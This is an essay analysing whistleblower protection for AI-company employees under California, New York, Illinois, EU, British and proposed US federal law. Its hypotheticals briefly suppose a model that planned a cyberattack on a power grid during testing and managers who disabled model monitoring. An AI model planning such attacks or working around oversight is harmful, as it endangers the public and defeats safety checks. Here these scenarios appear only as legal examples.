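Suppose an engineer who maintains the company's servers notices that managers have switched off a system for monitoring the model, to save computing power. SB 53's own whistleblower rules do not cover the engineer, who is not responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. If the framework promised the monitoring, the engineer can still report a violation under section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly preserves for other staff. If the framework never mentioned the monitoring and no other law required it, neither statute protects the engineer. A safety evaluator who gave the attorney general the same warning could be protected if the danger was catastrophic.

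A former evaluator who gives the test result to a newspaper has no protection under SB 53, however dangerous the model is. Their protection is less clear if they go to the attorney general instead, because the act refers to an "employee" and does not mention former employees. An employee fired for a disclosure can clearly sue. But if someone made the disclosure after leaving and the company then excluded them from a share sale, it could argue that they were no longer an employee. They would have a better argument against a gag clause they signed while still employed.

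### Whether the thresholds are too high

LawAI criticised the early draft with the example of a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on building and using conventional explosives. The criticism also applies to the final act, because its list of weapons does not include conventional explosives. An employee who knew that such a model might lead to hundreds of deaths could still have no protection for saying so. Gantt gives a more familiar example of models that encourage emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes in some users.

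The requirement of a single incident excludes large losses that are spread across many incidents. If a model helped 1,000 fraudsters steal $2 million each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold.

A defender of SB 53 could reply that an employee doesn't have to prove how bad the harm would be, only reasonably believe that it could exceed $1 billion. Nobody can say in advance whether a cyberattack would cost $800 million or $1.2 billion. The thresholds also don't apply to someone who reports a violation, such as a broken promise in a company's framework. But a company is unlikely to make promises about dangers that the act doesn't require it to address.

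High thresholds make more sense for the dangers a company's safety plans must cover than for the warnings it may punish. Safety plans are expensive, while a confidential warning about a model that might kill 30 people costs the company very little. The legislature could have kept the catastrophe threshold for safety plans and set a lower one for whistleblower protection.

### How New York dropped its provision

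Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, in March 2025. Section 1422 would have protected employees who told the developer or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the developer had broken no law. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, through certain weapons or through crimes by a model. Like SB 1047, the bill covered corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

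The provision was still in the bill on 12 May 2025, when *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (Whistleblower Network News, 2025) described it. The legislation tracker Plural (2025) lists amended versions from 16 May and 9 June. Lawmakers removed the provision in one of these versions before passing the bill in June, so Governor Kathy Hochul's later negotiations did not cause its removal.

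MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Bores originally listed four things AI companies need to do, one of which was not firing employees who flag risks. His office later said that New York's labour law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the section.

Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and agreed amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced most of the original with rules like California's. It has no whistleblower provision but leaves rights under other laws intact.

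Bores was mostly right about New York. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects warnings of a substantial and specific danger and sets no minimum number of deaths. Hogan Lovells' *New York Dramatically Expands Whistleblower Protection Law with Sweeping Amendments* notes that it also covers former employees. For many workers, section 740 is better than section 1422, which lawmakers dropped. But section 1422 would have let workers go straight to the attorney general, whereas section 740 usually requires them to try to notify their employer first. Section 1422 would also have protected unpaid advisers and expressly forbidden companies from preventing disclosures.

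The same reply is much weaker in California, where most of the leading developers are based. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees who report violations of law, so it does not help the server engineer who knows of a danger that breaks no law, or the safety evaluator who knows of one that falls below SB 53's thresholds.

### What Illinois added

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Section 20 of Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of the whistleblower provisions in California's SB 53, including the restriction of protection to safety staff and the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients of reports. Both laws require an anonymous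 reporting channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents this as an improvement on California's law.

Section 20 of the Illinois act omits California's provisions on legal fees, temporary orders and the contributing-factor standard, and another section states that the act creates no private right to sue. The attorney general can seek penalties for several kinds of violation, but not for retaliation. On its own, section 20 would give a dismissed safety evaluator very little recourse.

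The evaluator would do better to sue under Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which already protects any employee who in good faith warns a supervisor or a government agency of a substantial and specific danger. The server engineer would therefore be protected in Illinois, but not in California, for reporting a danger that involved no violation of the law.

The new law also adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act. From 2027, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act". The sentence applies to all employees and does not specify who must receive the disclosure. The Whistleblower Act's main provisions name recipients, such as supervisors and government agencies, so an employee could argue that lawmakers deliberately left this one open. On that reading, the law would protect an employee in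 Chicago who told a newspaper that the company had published a false safety report. A company would reply that lawmakers would have created such a broad right explicitly, and a court might agree. Even on the broader reading, the employee must be reporting a violation and not just a danger.

The Illinois law does not require developers to publish safety frameworks until 2028, so they will have fewer duties to violate in 2027. They must still report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20, and section 30 deals with duties under other laws. A court would probably apply the exemption as lawmakers intended, but an employee might want the mistake fixed before sending the state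 a confidential test result.

### Use of the laws by December 2026

Only California's provisions were in force in 2026, so nobody could yet rely on the Illinois law's whistleblower rules. Starting on 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish annual figures on the reports received from safety staff. The figures will be anonymous totals covering only reports that the attorney general has reviewed, so they will exclude those that employees made solely to a manager or a federal agency. California also exempts employees' reports from public records requests.

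Lawsuits are easier to see because court filings are normally public. But OpenAI's arbitration agreement covers whistleblowing and retaliation claims, and SB 53 does not expressly exempt claims brought under it from arbitration. An arbitrator could therefore decide a dismissed safety employee's SB 53 claim in private.

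## European and British law on disclosures to the public

European law sometimes protects an employee who takes a warning about a lawful AI model to a newspaper, while American law almost never does. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, has an article on public disclosures, and Britain has had rules on them since 1999.

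### What the directive protects

A directive sets goals that EU member states must meet through their own laws, so an employee normally relies on the national law that implements it, such as France's or Germany's. National laws may give more protection than the directive requires.

The directive protects people who report "breaches" of EU law in listed areas such as product safety, consumer protection and network security. Conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule counts as a breach even if it complies with the rule's wording. The whistleblower doesn't have to prove the breach, but must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true and that the directive covers it. Contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff qualify for protection, a much wider group than the safety employees whom California's SB 53 protects.

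Member states must forbid every form of retaliation, including blacklisting and financial loss. Financial loss should cover exclusion from a tender offer. A whistleblower who meets the directive's conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret, provided they reasonably believed they needed to reveal that information to expose the breach. A researcher could therefore publish that a model failed a safety test, but would rarely need to publish the prompts. No contract, including an arbitration agreement made before a dispute arises, can waive these rights.

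### When Article 15 lets someone go public

Under Article 15, a person can go public if they have reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting inside the company, and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. A researcher who reports to an authority on 1 September could publish in early December, or in March if the authority has good reason to take longer. The Right to Warn letter also allowed public disclosure once other processes had failed, but it set no deadline.

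Article 15 requires an external report, so telling only a manager is not enough. A guide for AI staff by Koivula and AIWI founder Koch suggests that an internal report will do.

Relying on this route is risky if the authority took some action. A regulator that examines the test and decides the safeguards are adequate has arguably taken appropriate action, however bad the researcher thinks the decision is. A researcher who reasonably but wrongly believes the authority failed to act may also be unprotected, because the text requires an actual failure.

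A whistleblower can go public without first reporting to the authorities if they reasonably believe that the breach may be "an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because the damage would be irreversible. Because of the word "or", an obvious danger can qualify even if it is not imminent. Suppose a company is about to publish the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, and has skipped the safety assessment the law requires. Nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them, so this is among the clearest cases involving AI. A model that runs only on the company's servers is a harder case, because the company can switch it off.

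A person can also go straight to the public if they reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively. As examples of the second ground, the directive gives cases where the authority may be colluding with the company or where someone may destroy evidence. The authority's likely failure must result from "the particular circumstances of the case", so a general complaint that regulators don't understand AI would probably not qualify. A good anonymous channel makes it harder to argue that reporting would lead to retaliation, unless very few people knew about the problem.

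### How the AI Act extends the directive

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. Its Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the directive to infringements of the act and took effect on 2 August 2026. AIWI has argued that the directive already covered the act before then, because the act is a product safety law. That argument could help someone whose employer punished them over an earlier report.

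The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists cyberattacks, loss of control and biological incidents among these risks. Releasing a model with weak safeguards could therefore be illegal in Europe even if it broke no law in California, and an employee who reasonably suspected this could report it.

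In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed parts of the act but did not amend Article 87. It delayed the main rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The delay still matters to whistleblowers, because a company cannot breach a rule that does not yet apply. However, the directive also covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", which might help someone who learns that the company plans to ignore the rules once they start.

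Article 87 leaves some important gaps. It covers only infringements of the act, so an employee cannot rely on it to report a dangerous model if the company has complied with the act. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether Article 87 protects warnings about a model that the company uses only internally. The directive also leaves the rules on classified information in place, so it may not protect someone working on a secret military project.

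National law can create another gap if a country has failed to implement a directive properly, because employees cannot normally enforce a directive against a private company. They could argue that this limit does not matter here because Article 87 belongs to a regulation, which applies directly, but they would risk losing their jobs if this untested argument failed.

### The AI Office's reporting channel

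The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously, in any EU language, and attach documents. They can then answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their name.

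AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) explains that three staff members receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information. AIWI contributed to the channel's policies but acknowledges that it cannot verify how well they work. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* adds that the Office confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within 14 whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

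An employee who wants to stay anonymous needs to choose the right form. The Office also runs a general complaints tool and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model, and both require a name, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that the general tool does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. A researcher who used it to report a dangerous model would therefore give their name in a complaint the Office would not accept.

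The directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national authorities. It is less clear whether an employee who reported to the AI Office and received no response could then go to the press and still be protected, because Article 15 refers to reports made under the chapters on reporting to companies and national authorities. A cautious employee could also send the same report to a national authority.

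People outside Europe can use the channel too, but AIWI points out that an employee in California would get no EU protection against retaliation. They would have to rely on anonymity instead.

### Britain's rules on going to the press

Britain left the EU before the deadline for implementing the directive, so its protection comes from the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. Parliament added the whistleblowing rules to that Act through the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The danger need not involve breaking a law, and it can be in the United Kingdom or elsewhere.

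The requirement that something be "likely" can be hard to meet. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a consultant warned that a company's planned redundancies could break employment law. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the breach had to be probable, not merely possible. An AI researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe might still meet this test, because the act refers to people being endangered, not harmed, and most people would say that a 10% chance of death endangers them.

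A worker who goes to the press must satisfy further conditions. Under section 43G, headed *Disclosure in other cases* (2020), the worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain, so someone who sells the story could lose protection. One of three things must also be true:

1. The worker reasonably believes that the employer will retaliate if they report to it or to an official body.
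2. No official body is responsible for the problem, and the worker reasonably believes that the employer is likely to hide or destroy the evidence.
3. The worker has already told the employer or an official body substantially the same thing.

Finally, going to that recipient must be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal considers, among other things, who received the information, how serious the problem is and what the employer did about any earlier report.

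Section 43H removes the three alternative conditions when a failure is "exceptionally serious". The worker can go public without telling anyone first, but must still meet the tests of truth, personal gain and reasonableness. A model that could shut down hospitals would probably qualify, but one that gives some customers bad financial advice would not.

In Britain, a contract term is void to the extent that it stops someone from making a protected disclosure. So even a lifetime ban on criticising the company cannot stop staff from making one. The ban could still apply to an ordinary complaint about the company's strategy, which would not be a protected disclosure.

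An employee can claim for dismissal from the first day in the job, and the usual statutory cap on compensation does not apply, according to Legal 500's *What The Government’s Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026). The lack of a cap matters for AI staff, whose lost equity may be worth far more than their salary.

### One warning in London, Paris and San Francisco

Suppose an American developer employs three researchers in these cities. All three know that its new model planned a cyberattack on a power grid during a test. They tell their managers, who reply that the safeguards are good enough. Two weeks after the model goes on sale, each researcher publishes the test result without the prompts, and the company fires all three. The model's release was lawful everywhere, and all three employment contracts specify California law.

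Under the EU's Rome I Regulation, which Britain kept after Brexit, choosing California law in a contract cannot remove employment rights that are mandatory where the person usually works. Britain's *Employment Rights Act 1996* applies whatever law governs the contract, and generally stops employees from signing away their right to go to a tribunal. The San Francisco researcher cannot gain French protection by publishing the warning during a week in Paris. But Koivula and Koch think that people outside the EU are covered if they have an EU employment contract, so a French contract might have helped.

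The London researcher has a good case. They can rely on the danger alone, and they met one of section 43G's alternative conditions by telling a manager first. British law sets no waiting period, but the tribunal might think two weeks was too short, or that the researcher should have asked the government's AI Security Institute to examine the model. The researcher could then argue that a threat to the power grid was exceptionally serious.

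The researcher in Paris could also be protected even though the release was lawful, because France's whistleblower law, which parliament amended in 2022 to implement the directive, also covers "a threat or harm to the general interest". But the researcher told only a manager, so they cannot say that an authority failed to act. They would have to show that there was an imminent or manifest danger, or that reporting to an authority would have been dangerous or useless. The company would reply that the AI Office could have ordered it to fix or withdraw the model. The Paris researcher's case is therefore weaker than the London researcher's, but it would have been much stronger if they had reported to an authority and it had not acted within three months.

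France protects more disclosures than the directive requires. In a country that protects only reports of breaches, the researcher would also need reasonable grounds to believe that the release infringed the AI Act. The researcher could have had such grounds even though the release turned out to be lawful.

The San Francisco researcher would almost certainly have no claim under whistleblower law. Reporting to the AI Office instead would not have helped much, because section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers violations of American law. This researcher would need a contractual promise that covers statements to the press.

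The ranking changes if the company punishes the researchers through their equity. French labour law expressly forbids retaliation in the distribution of shares. British law forbids an employer to harm a worker for whistleblowing, but the American parent usually issues the shares and could argue that it is not the employer. Chris Day, a hospital doctor who warned about understaffing in intensive care, spent years in court over a similar argument by the body that ran his training. In 2017 the Court of Appeal let his claim against that body continue.

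### How the protections work in practice

Many countries missed the December 2021 deadline for implementing the directive, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered five of them to pay penalties, including €34 million for Germany. All 27 EU countries had adopted laws by July 2025, but Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report that found problems with several countries' laws, including their protection against retaliation. They add that countries have implemented the rules on public disclosure differently, often making it a last resort.

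The authorities that receive the reports are also small or unfinished. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point for the AI Act, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), which cites a European Parliament briefing. In the same article, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through Parliament, complains that the EU learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. The whistleblower channel had been open for eight months by then, so either no insider had used it to report the attack or Benifei had not heard of such a report.

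Even successful whistleblowers can wait years. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist confidential documents about companies' tax arrangements. PwC dismissed him, and a court fined him €1,000. In 2023, about eight years after he lost his job, the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 12 votes to 5 that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression. It awarded him only €15,000, plus €40,000 for costs. The court accepted that whistleblowing can deserve protection even when it exposes conduct that is lawful but reprehensible, which is encouraging for AI staff in Britain and France.

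The most serious criticism of both systems is that an employee has to predict how a court will apply several vague tests before deciding whether to speak. These include whether the danger was manifest, whether the regulator responded appropriately, and whether the choice of newspaper was reasonable. Although some vagueness is unavoidable if the law is to protect urgent warnings without protecting every leak, a researcher with a large equity stake will probably want more certainty than a lawyer can give.

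Critics of British law also complain about its complexity. Wessex Scene's *Whistleblowing* (2025), a student newspaper article, notes that almost 100 regulators handle whistleblowing and do not all define it the same way. None has general responsibility for AI safety, so a researcher may struggle to find the right one. The article backs a bill to create an independent Office of the Whistleblower.

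### Proposed changes in Britain

The British government opened its own consultation on 12 October 2026. It closes on 8 January 2027, and the government expects to respond later that year, according to Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026). One question is whether the listed kinds of wrongdoing cover AI risks. Howard Kennedy's *Whistleblowing* (2026) mentions threats to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. An explicit category could help an employee who knows of a serious threat to national security but cannot show that anyone's health or safety is likely to be endangered.

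The government may also make it easier to report to regulators by no longer requiring workers to believe that their information is substantially true. It is considering requiring private employers with at least 50 staff to have whistleblowing procedures, but this would probably change little because most large and medium-sized businesses already have them, according to Slaughter and May's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026). Whistleblowers who have just been dismissed might benefit more from a longer deadline for seeking interim relief, which can keep their pay going until the case ends. They currently have seven days to ask a tribunal for it, and the government may extend this to 14, according to VWV's *The Government Is Consulting On Changes To Whistleblowing Protections* (2026).

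The main proposals on outside reporting concern regulators and trade unions, so the conditions for going to a newspaper would probably change little.

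## Federal bills to protect AI whistleblowers

New York and Illinois give some protection to a researcher who warns an American official about a dangerous but lawful AI model. California limits that protection to safety staff. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a short federal bill, would extend it to the whole country. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025.

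### What S. 1792 would protect

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work on safety or for an AI developer. It defines an "employer" as anyone engaged in commerce who pays the person for work, so a nurse could rely on the bill after warning that a hospital's diagnostic software misses heart attacks.

It protects two kinds of information. The first concerns an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or above the state of the art. For example, a contractor who finds that hundreds of staff can copy an unreleased model's weights onto a laptop could report this without showing that anyone had taken the weights or that a theft would hurt anybody. The same lapse would not count if the model were three years old, because it would no longer be state of the art.

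The second concerns an "AI violation", which is either a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to "appropriately respond" when AI may pose a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety. The danger doesn't have to involve a minimum number of deaths, so a warning about a model that might help kill 30 people could qualify, although 30 deaths is below the threshold in California's SB 53. In either case, the employee can be wrong as long as the belief is reasonable.

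The bill's requirement that the company responded poorly to the danger is a problem. The company in the earlier example would say that it responded appropriately, because it added safeguards before releasing the model that planned cyberattacks. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose amendments to the bill on behalf of AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They point out that no other federal whistleblower law has this requirement, and argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and the poor response. That slightly overstates the burden, because a reasonable belief is enough for both.

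Another flaw in the wording is that, read literally, it protects a warning about a danger only after the company has failed to respond. The first person to notice a danger usually tells a manager before the company has had time to act, so the bill would not protect that warning. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase about failing to respond so that the danger alone is enough, as it is for federal employees.

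An employee could take the information to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they could tell a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate or act.

S. 1792 would not protect an employee for making a statement to the press or giving a test result to an outside evaluator such as METR. If an employee told both the Attorney General and a newspaper, the company could argue that it fired the employee for talking to the newspaper.

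The bill also protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure. The existing federal immunity for revealing trade secrets covers reports of suspected lawbreaking, but releasing a dangerous model may not break any law. A company could therefore argue that an employee acted unlawfully by sending officials a trade secret to prove such a danger. A court would probably resist a reading that defeated so much of the bill's purpose, but an employee would be wise to leave anything a competitor could copy out of the disclosure.

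### Complaints and remedies

An employer could not fire, demote, threaten, blacklist or harass someone for a protected disclosure, or discriminate against them in the terms of their employment "or post-employment". The post-employment protection could matter a great deal to a former employee who still holds equity.

The employee would first complain to the Labor Department, under the procedure Congress created for airline whistleblowers. That procedure uses the same contributing-factor standard as SB 53. An employee who had no final decision after 180 days could sue in federal court and ask for a jury, as under Sarbanes-Oxley.

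Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions a six-year time limit. S. 1792 allows a lawsuit up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after the employee learns the important facts, with an outer limit of ten years. But the employee must first complain to the Labor Department. The airline procedure allows only 90 days for that complaint, and S. 1792 sets no different deadline. A researcher fired on 1 March would therefore probably have to file the complaint by 30 May, and one who relied on the six-year figure could lose the claim.

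An employee who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. The department or the court could add "any other appropriate remedy". The bill offers no reward for information.

No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the employee into arbitration first. OpenAI's arbitration agreement would therefore not keep these claims out of court. SB 53 has no such express guarantee.

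### Eighteen months in Congress

Grassley's bill had support from both parties at the start. Its co-sponsors were Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz (Senator Coons's office, 2025). The co-sponsors of a matching House bill include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

Although Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill went to the committee responsible for health, education and labour. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in June 2025 in support of the bill, according to the Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A year later, LegisLetter's tracker page, *S. 1792*, showed no action since the bill's referral.

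In June 2026 supporters also tried to add whistleblower protections to the annual defence authorisation bill through an amendment. Congress passes a version of that bill almost every year, so sponsors of stalled measures often try to attach them to it.

In late September, shortly before senators left to campaign, Grassley sought to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, which is the quickest way to pass a bill but allows a single senator to block it. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators from both parties repeatedly blocking such requests that week, including one for a bill on children's online safety.

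Legal 500 reports Grassley's attempt to fast-track his bill but does not name who objected. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. One was probably Senator John Kennedy's bill to require a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, which Rand Paul blocked. If the other was Grassley's, the objection came from his own party. One objection is enough to block a fast-track attempt even if the other 99 senators support the bill, so the failure is little evidence of how many senators oppose it.

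S. 1792 was still pending in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Congress had not settled the final defence bill at the start of December, and the public argument over its AI provisions was mostly about chip exports to China. It was therefore too early to say whether the bill would include any protection for AI whistleblowers.

If S. 1792 does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Grassley will lose his chairmanship. This may not hurt the bill much, because three of its five original co-sponsors are Democrats.

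A narrower bill, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, is also before Congress. It was on the House calendar for 30 November 2026, according to Newsroom America. A 2013 law protects employees of federal contractors who report, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law may already help AI staff whose employer sells models to the government, though a company could argue that the danger must be connected with the contract.

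### The House package and its effect on state law

Obernolte also released a much larger House proposal on 4 June 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, includes whistleblower protections (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Its main safety duties would apply to companies that have trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawyers at DLA Piper, whom Hendrix cites, think these duties draw on the laws in California, New York and Illinois. If the whistleblower terms also follow those laws, they would protect far fewer people than S. 1792, because the California and Illinois rules cover only safety staff.

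Eleven bills carrying most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but the safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte hoped would get a hearing in November. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the act would make developers publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review.

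These duties would help whistleblowers indirectly. If federal law required a company to follow its safety plan, an employee who revealed a breach would be reporting a violation of federal law, and both S. 1792 and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code cover such reports. But a duty to write a plan does not by itself bar a company from firing an employee who reports that it ignored the plan.

The draft would also preempt, or override, some state laws. For three years, unless Congress extended the period, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still enforce laws of general application and rules on models already in use. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

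California's safety staff could lose the most. SB 53's whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code and concern how a company treats its staff, so the state could argue that they do not regulate the development of models. But they apply only to companies that train such models, and they are part of a law that Trahan's office expects to replace. If federal law overrode these rules, a safety evaluator who warned the state attorney general of a catastrophic but lawful danger would lose the only California statute that clearly protects the warning. The company would also no longer have to run an anonymous channel for such reports.

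Section 1102.5 would survive as a general law but would protect fewer disclosures. Without SB 53, an engineer who reveals that a company broke its published safety framework would need to point to a federal rule the company had broken.

New York's whistleblowers would lose much less, because they rely on the state's general labour law. Illinois would lose its rules for safety staff but keep its broader Whistleblower Act.

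Groups including Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, criticised the preemption clause. A safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only less strict state laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

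That would be an improvement, but it is hard to say which of two whistleblower laws is stricter. A federal law might cover every engineer but require them to prove more than California law does. Congress could avoid the problem by adding a sentence that leaves all state whistleblower protections in force.

Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill, which would stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, called it "really wrong-headed", mainly because anyone trying to halt dangerous training would find it very hard to do so. The bill could also weaken section 1102.5 in the same way as the House draft. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the preemption language.

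### Silencing contracts, outside testers and equity

When Senator Grassley introduced S. 1792, he complained about AI companies' severance and confidentiality agreements. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from his office, describes their "chilling effect" on people who want to disclose information to the government. Companies could still use these agreements under the bill, but could not rely on them against someone who had made a protected disclosure. A company could therefore give every departing employee a contract that appeared to ban reports to Congress, and it would face no penalty even if every employee believed the ban was valid.

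Gitau and colleagues propose fixing this with a rule modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. Employers could not "impede, interfere with, restrict, or discourage" protected activity, including by "imposing, maintaining, enforcing, or threatening to enforce" an agreement that people could reasonably understand to restrict it. The test would therefore be how an ordinary employee would understand the contract. OpenAI's General Release, which had conflicting paragraphs on reports to agencies, might well have failed that test.

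They also propose fines of up to $10,000 for an individual and up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for an organisation, for each violation. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 1% is $500 million. But as drafted, the fines apply only to violations of subsection (a), the ban on retaliation. A company that used silencing contracts would face no fine unless Congress put the ban on those contracts in the same subsection. Congress would also need to define a violation. If each contract counted separately, the maximum fine for 500 of them would be five times the company's annual revenue, which no court would impose.

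The second gap concerns outside testers. Evaluation groups often test a developer's models without payment, so the developer is not their employer under the bill. A METR researcher who reported a developer to the Attorney General could bring a claim against METR for firing them, but not against the developer for cutting off their access to its models.

The amendment would cover any person "granted access to a non-public AI system or related safety-relevant information" under a written agreement. Because "person" can include an organisation, METR itself could sue. The amendment would also expand the definition of employer to cover companies that can influence a tester's work through a contract, even an unpaid one.

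The amendment is a good idea, but its wording would also cover thousands of customers who sign up to try an unreleased product. Developers might respond by giving outsiders less access, because withdrawing it later would risk a lawsuit. Limiting the amendment to people who test or audit a model for safety would make that less likely.

The third gap is that the bill never mentions equity. Gitau and colleagues think employees could probably recover lost vested equity under the current text, and perhaps count unvested equity as back pay, but there is little case law. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California appeals court held that stock options are not wages. The amendment would define back pay as "including benefits such as, but not limited to, equity or equity-like compensation".

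Median pay for Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose an engineer earns that amount, half of it in equity, and is out of work for a year after being fired. If back pay is doubled but covers only salary, the engineer recovers 2 × $278,500 = $557,000. That equals the full loss if the share price has not changed since the grant. If the price has tripled, the loss is $278,500 + $835,500 = $1,114,000 and the engineer recovers only half of it, so the amendment would matter most at companies whose shares are rising fast.

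### Going public and the other amendments

Gitau and colleagues would also protect some public disclosures. A person could go public in any of these situations:

- They had reported the problem and nobody had taken adequate action within a reasonable time.
- They reasonably believed there was an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- They reasonably believed that reporting through other channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or hidden evidence.

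The protection would not cover classified information. These conditions resemble those in the EU directive but are more generous in one respect, since a report to a manager would be enough to start the waiting period, whereas the directive requires a report to an authority.

American law already lets many government employees warn the press about a "substantial and specific danger", a phrase that S. 1792 also uses. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the government was cancelling air marshals' overnight missions during a hijacking alert. The government fired him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in his favour because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure. The amendment would give staff at AI companies a more limited version of this right, so describing direct disclosure to the public as unprecedented in the United States, as some have, goes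 a little far.

The table applies SB 53, S. 1792 and the amended bill to several people from the earlier examples.

| Disclosure | SB 53 | S. 1792 | S. 1792 as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety evaluator warns a federal agency of a lawful danger to 30 people | No | Yes, if the company seems to have responded badly | Yes |
| An engineer outside the safety team warns a federal agency of a lawful danger | No | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
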